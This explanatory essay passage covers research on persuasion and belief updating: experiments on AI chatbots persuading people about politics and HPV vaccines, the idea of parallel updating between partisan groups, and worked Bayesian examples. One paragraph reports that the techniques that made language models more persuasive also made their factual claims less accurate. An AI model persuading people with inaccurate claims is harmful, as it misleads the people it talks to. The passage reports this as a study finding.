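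Tailoring an argument to the individual may matter less than how much information it contains. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, while tailoring made little difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people who respond to information can be misled by it.

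Results on vaccines are more modest. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV. A three-minute conversation with a chatbot raised their intention to vaccinate by roughly 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. But standard public health material worked at least as well, and its effect was still present after 45 days, whereas the chatbots' effect had faded by 15 days.

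The difference in persistence may come from the topics, the length of the conversations or what the researchers measured. Conspiracy believers rated whether a claim was true, while parents rated what they intended to do, which depends on more than their beliefs about the vaccine. The comparison with ordinary health material also matters, because an AI conversation can do better than an unrelated chat without doing better than a well-written leaflet.

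These experiments cannot show whether a chatbot would reduce a partisan gap. Costello and colleagues gave each person arguments against a belief that person already held, and Sehgal and colleagues recruited only hesitant parents. A test of the updating claim would have to give two opposing groups the same evidence, and neither study did. If only the doubters on a divided topic used a chatbot, the gap would narrow simply because the other side had received nothing. If both sides used it, the result would depend on whether doubters moved further than people who already accepted the science.

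### Moving together without getting closer

Two groups can both learn from evidence while the gap between them stays the same. Political scientists call this parallel updating. Suppose new evidence persuaded another 5% of each party's members that human pollution is raising temperatures. Gallup's 2026 figures would rise from 90% to 95% among Democrats and from 28% to 33% among Republicans. Many more Americans would accept the science, but the gap would still be 62 points.

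In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents updated their beliefs about deterrence in parallel. Replacing a set of reports that favoured one side with a set that favoured the other moved both groups by about one point, and the gap between them was 2.2 points with either set. The same change moved supporters' level of support for the death penalty by about 0.7 points, but opponents' by about 0.2. Parallel updating is therefore only a rough description of many results.

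Equal movement does not show that both sides judged the evidence equally fairly. Suppose two people estimate a quantity on a scale from 0 to 10, and new evidence suggests that the answer is 9. If both are equally sure of their estimates and give the evidence the same weight, *k*, each should move according to

*new estimate = old estimate + k × (9 − old estimate)*.

If the evidence points to 9 and each person moves a tenth of the way toward it (*k* = 0.1), a believer who starts at 8 moves to 8.1 and a doubter who starts at 2 moves to 2.7. The doubter moves seven times as far because he started further from the evidence, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4. If both had moved by 0.1 instead, the doubter would have given the evidence only a seventh of the weight that the believer did. That might be bias, or the doubter might have had good reason to be surer of the original estimate.

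The answer is different for a claim that is simply true or false. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely and another 20%, and both see evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds. The first person's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%, and the second's from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. The gap between their percentages narrows from 60 points to 56, even though both changed their odds by the same factor. Ratings from 1 to 7 do not correspond neatly to either calculation, and Guess and Coppock note that political scientists have long disagreed about whether unbiased learning should produce convergence or parallel movement. An unchanged gap on such a scale therefore cannot show whether one side was biased.

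People who treat evidence in the same way should still converge if they receive enough of it. In the example with estimates of 8 and 2, each equally strong piece of evidence cuts the gap by a tenth as long as *k* stays at 0.1, so seven pieces would cut it by about half. But the effects have to accumulate. If the effect of each message fades before the next one arrives, as often happens with corrections, the two people will keep returning to their original estimates. They will also stay apart if one of them hears a trusted politician dispute every new study, even though both move towards the evidence each time a researcher shows it to them.
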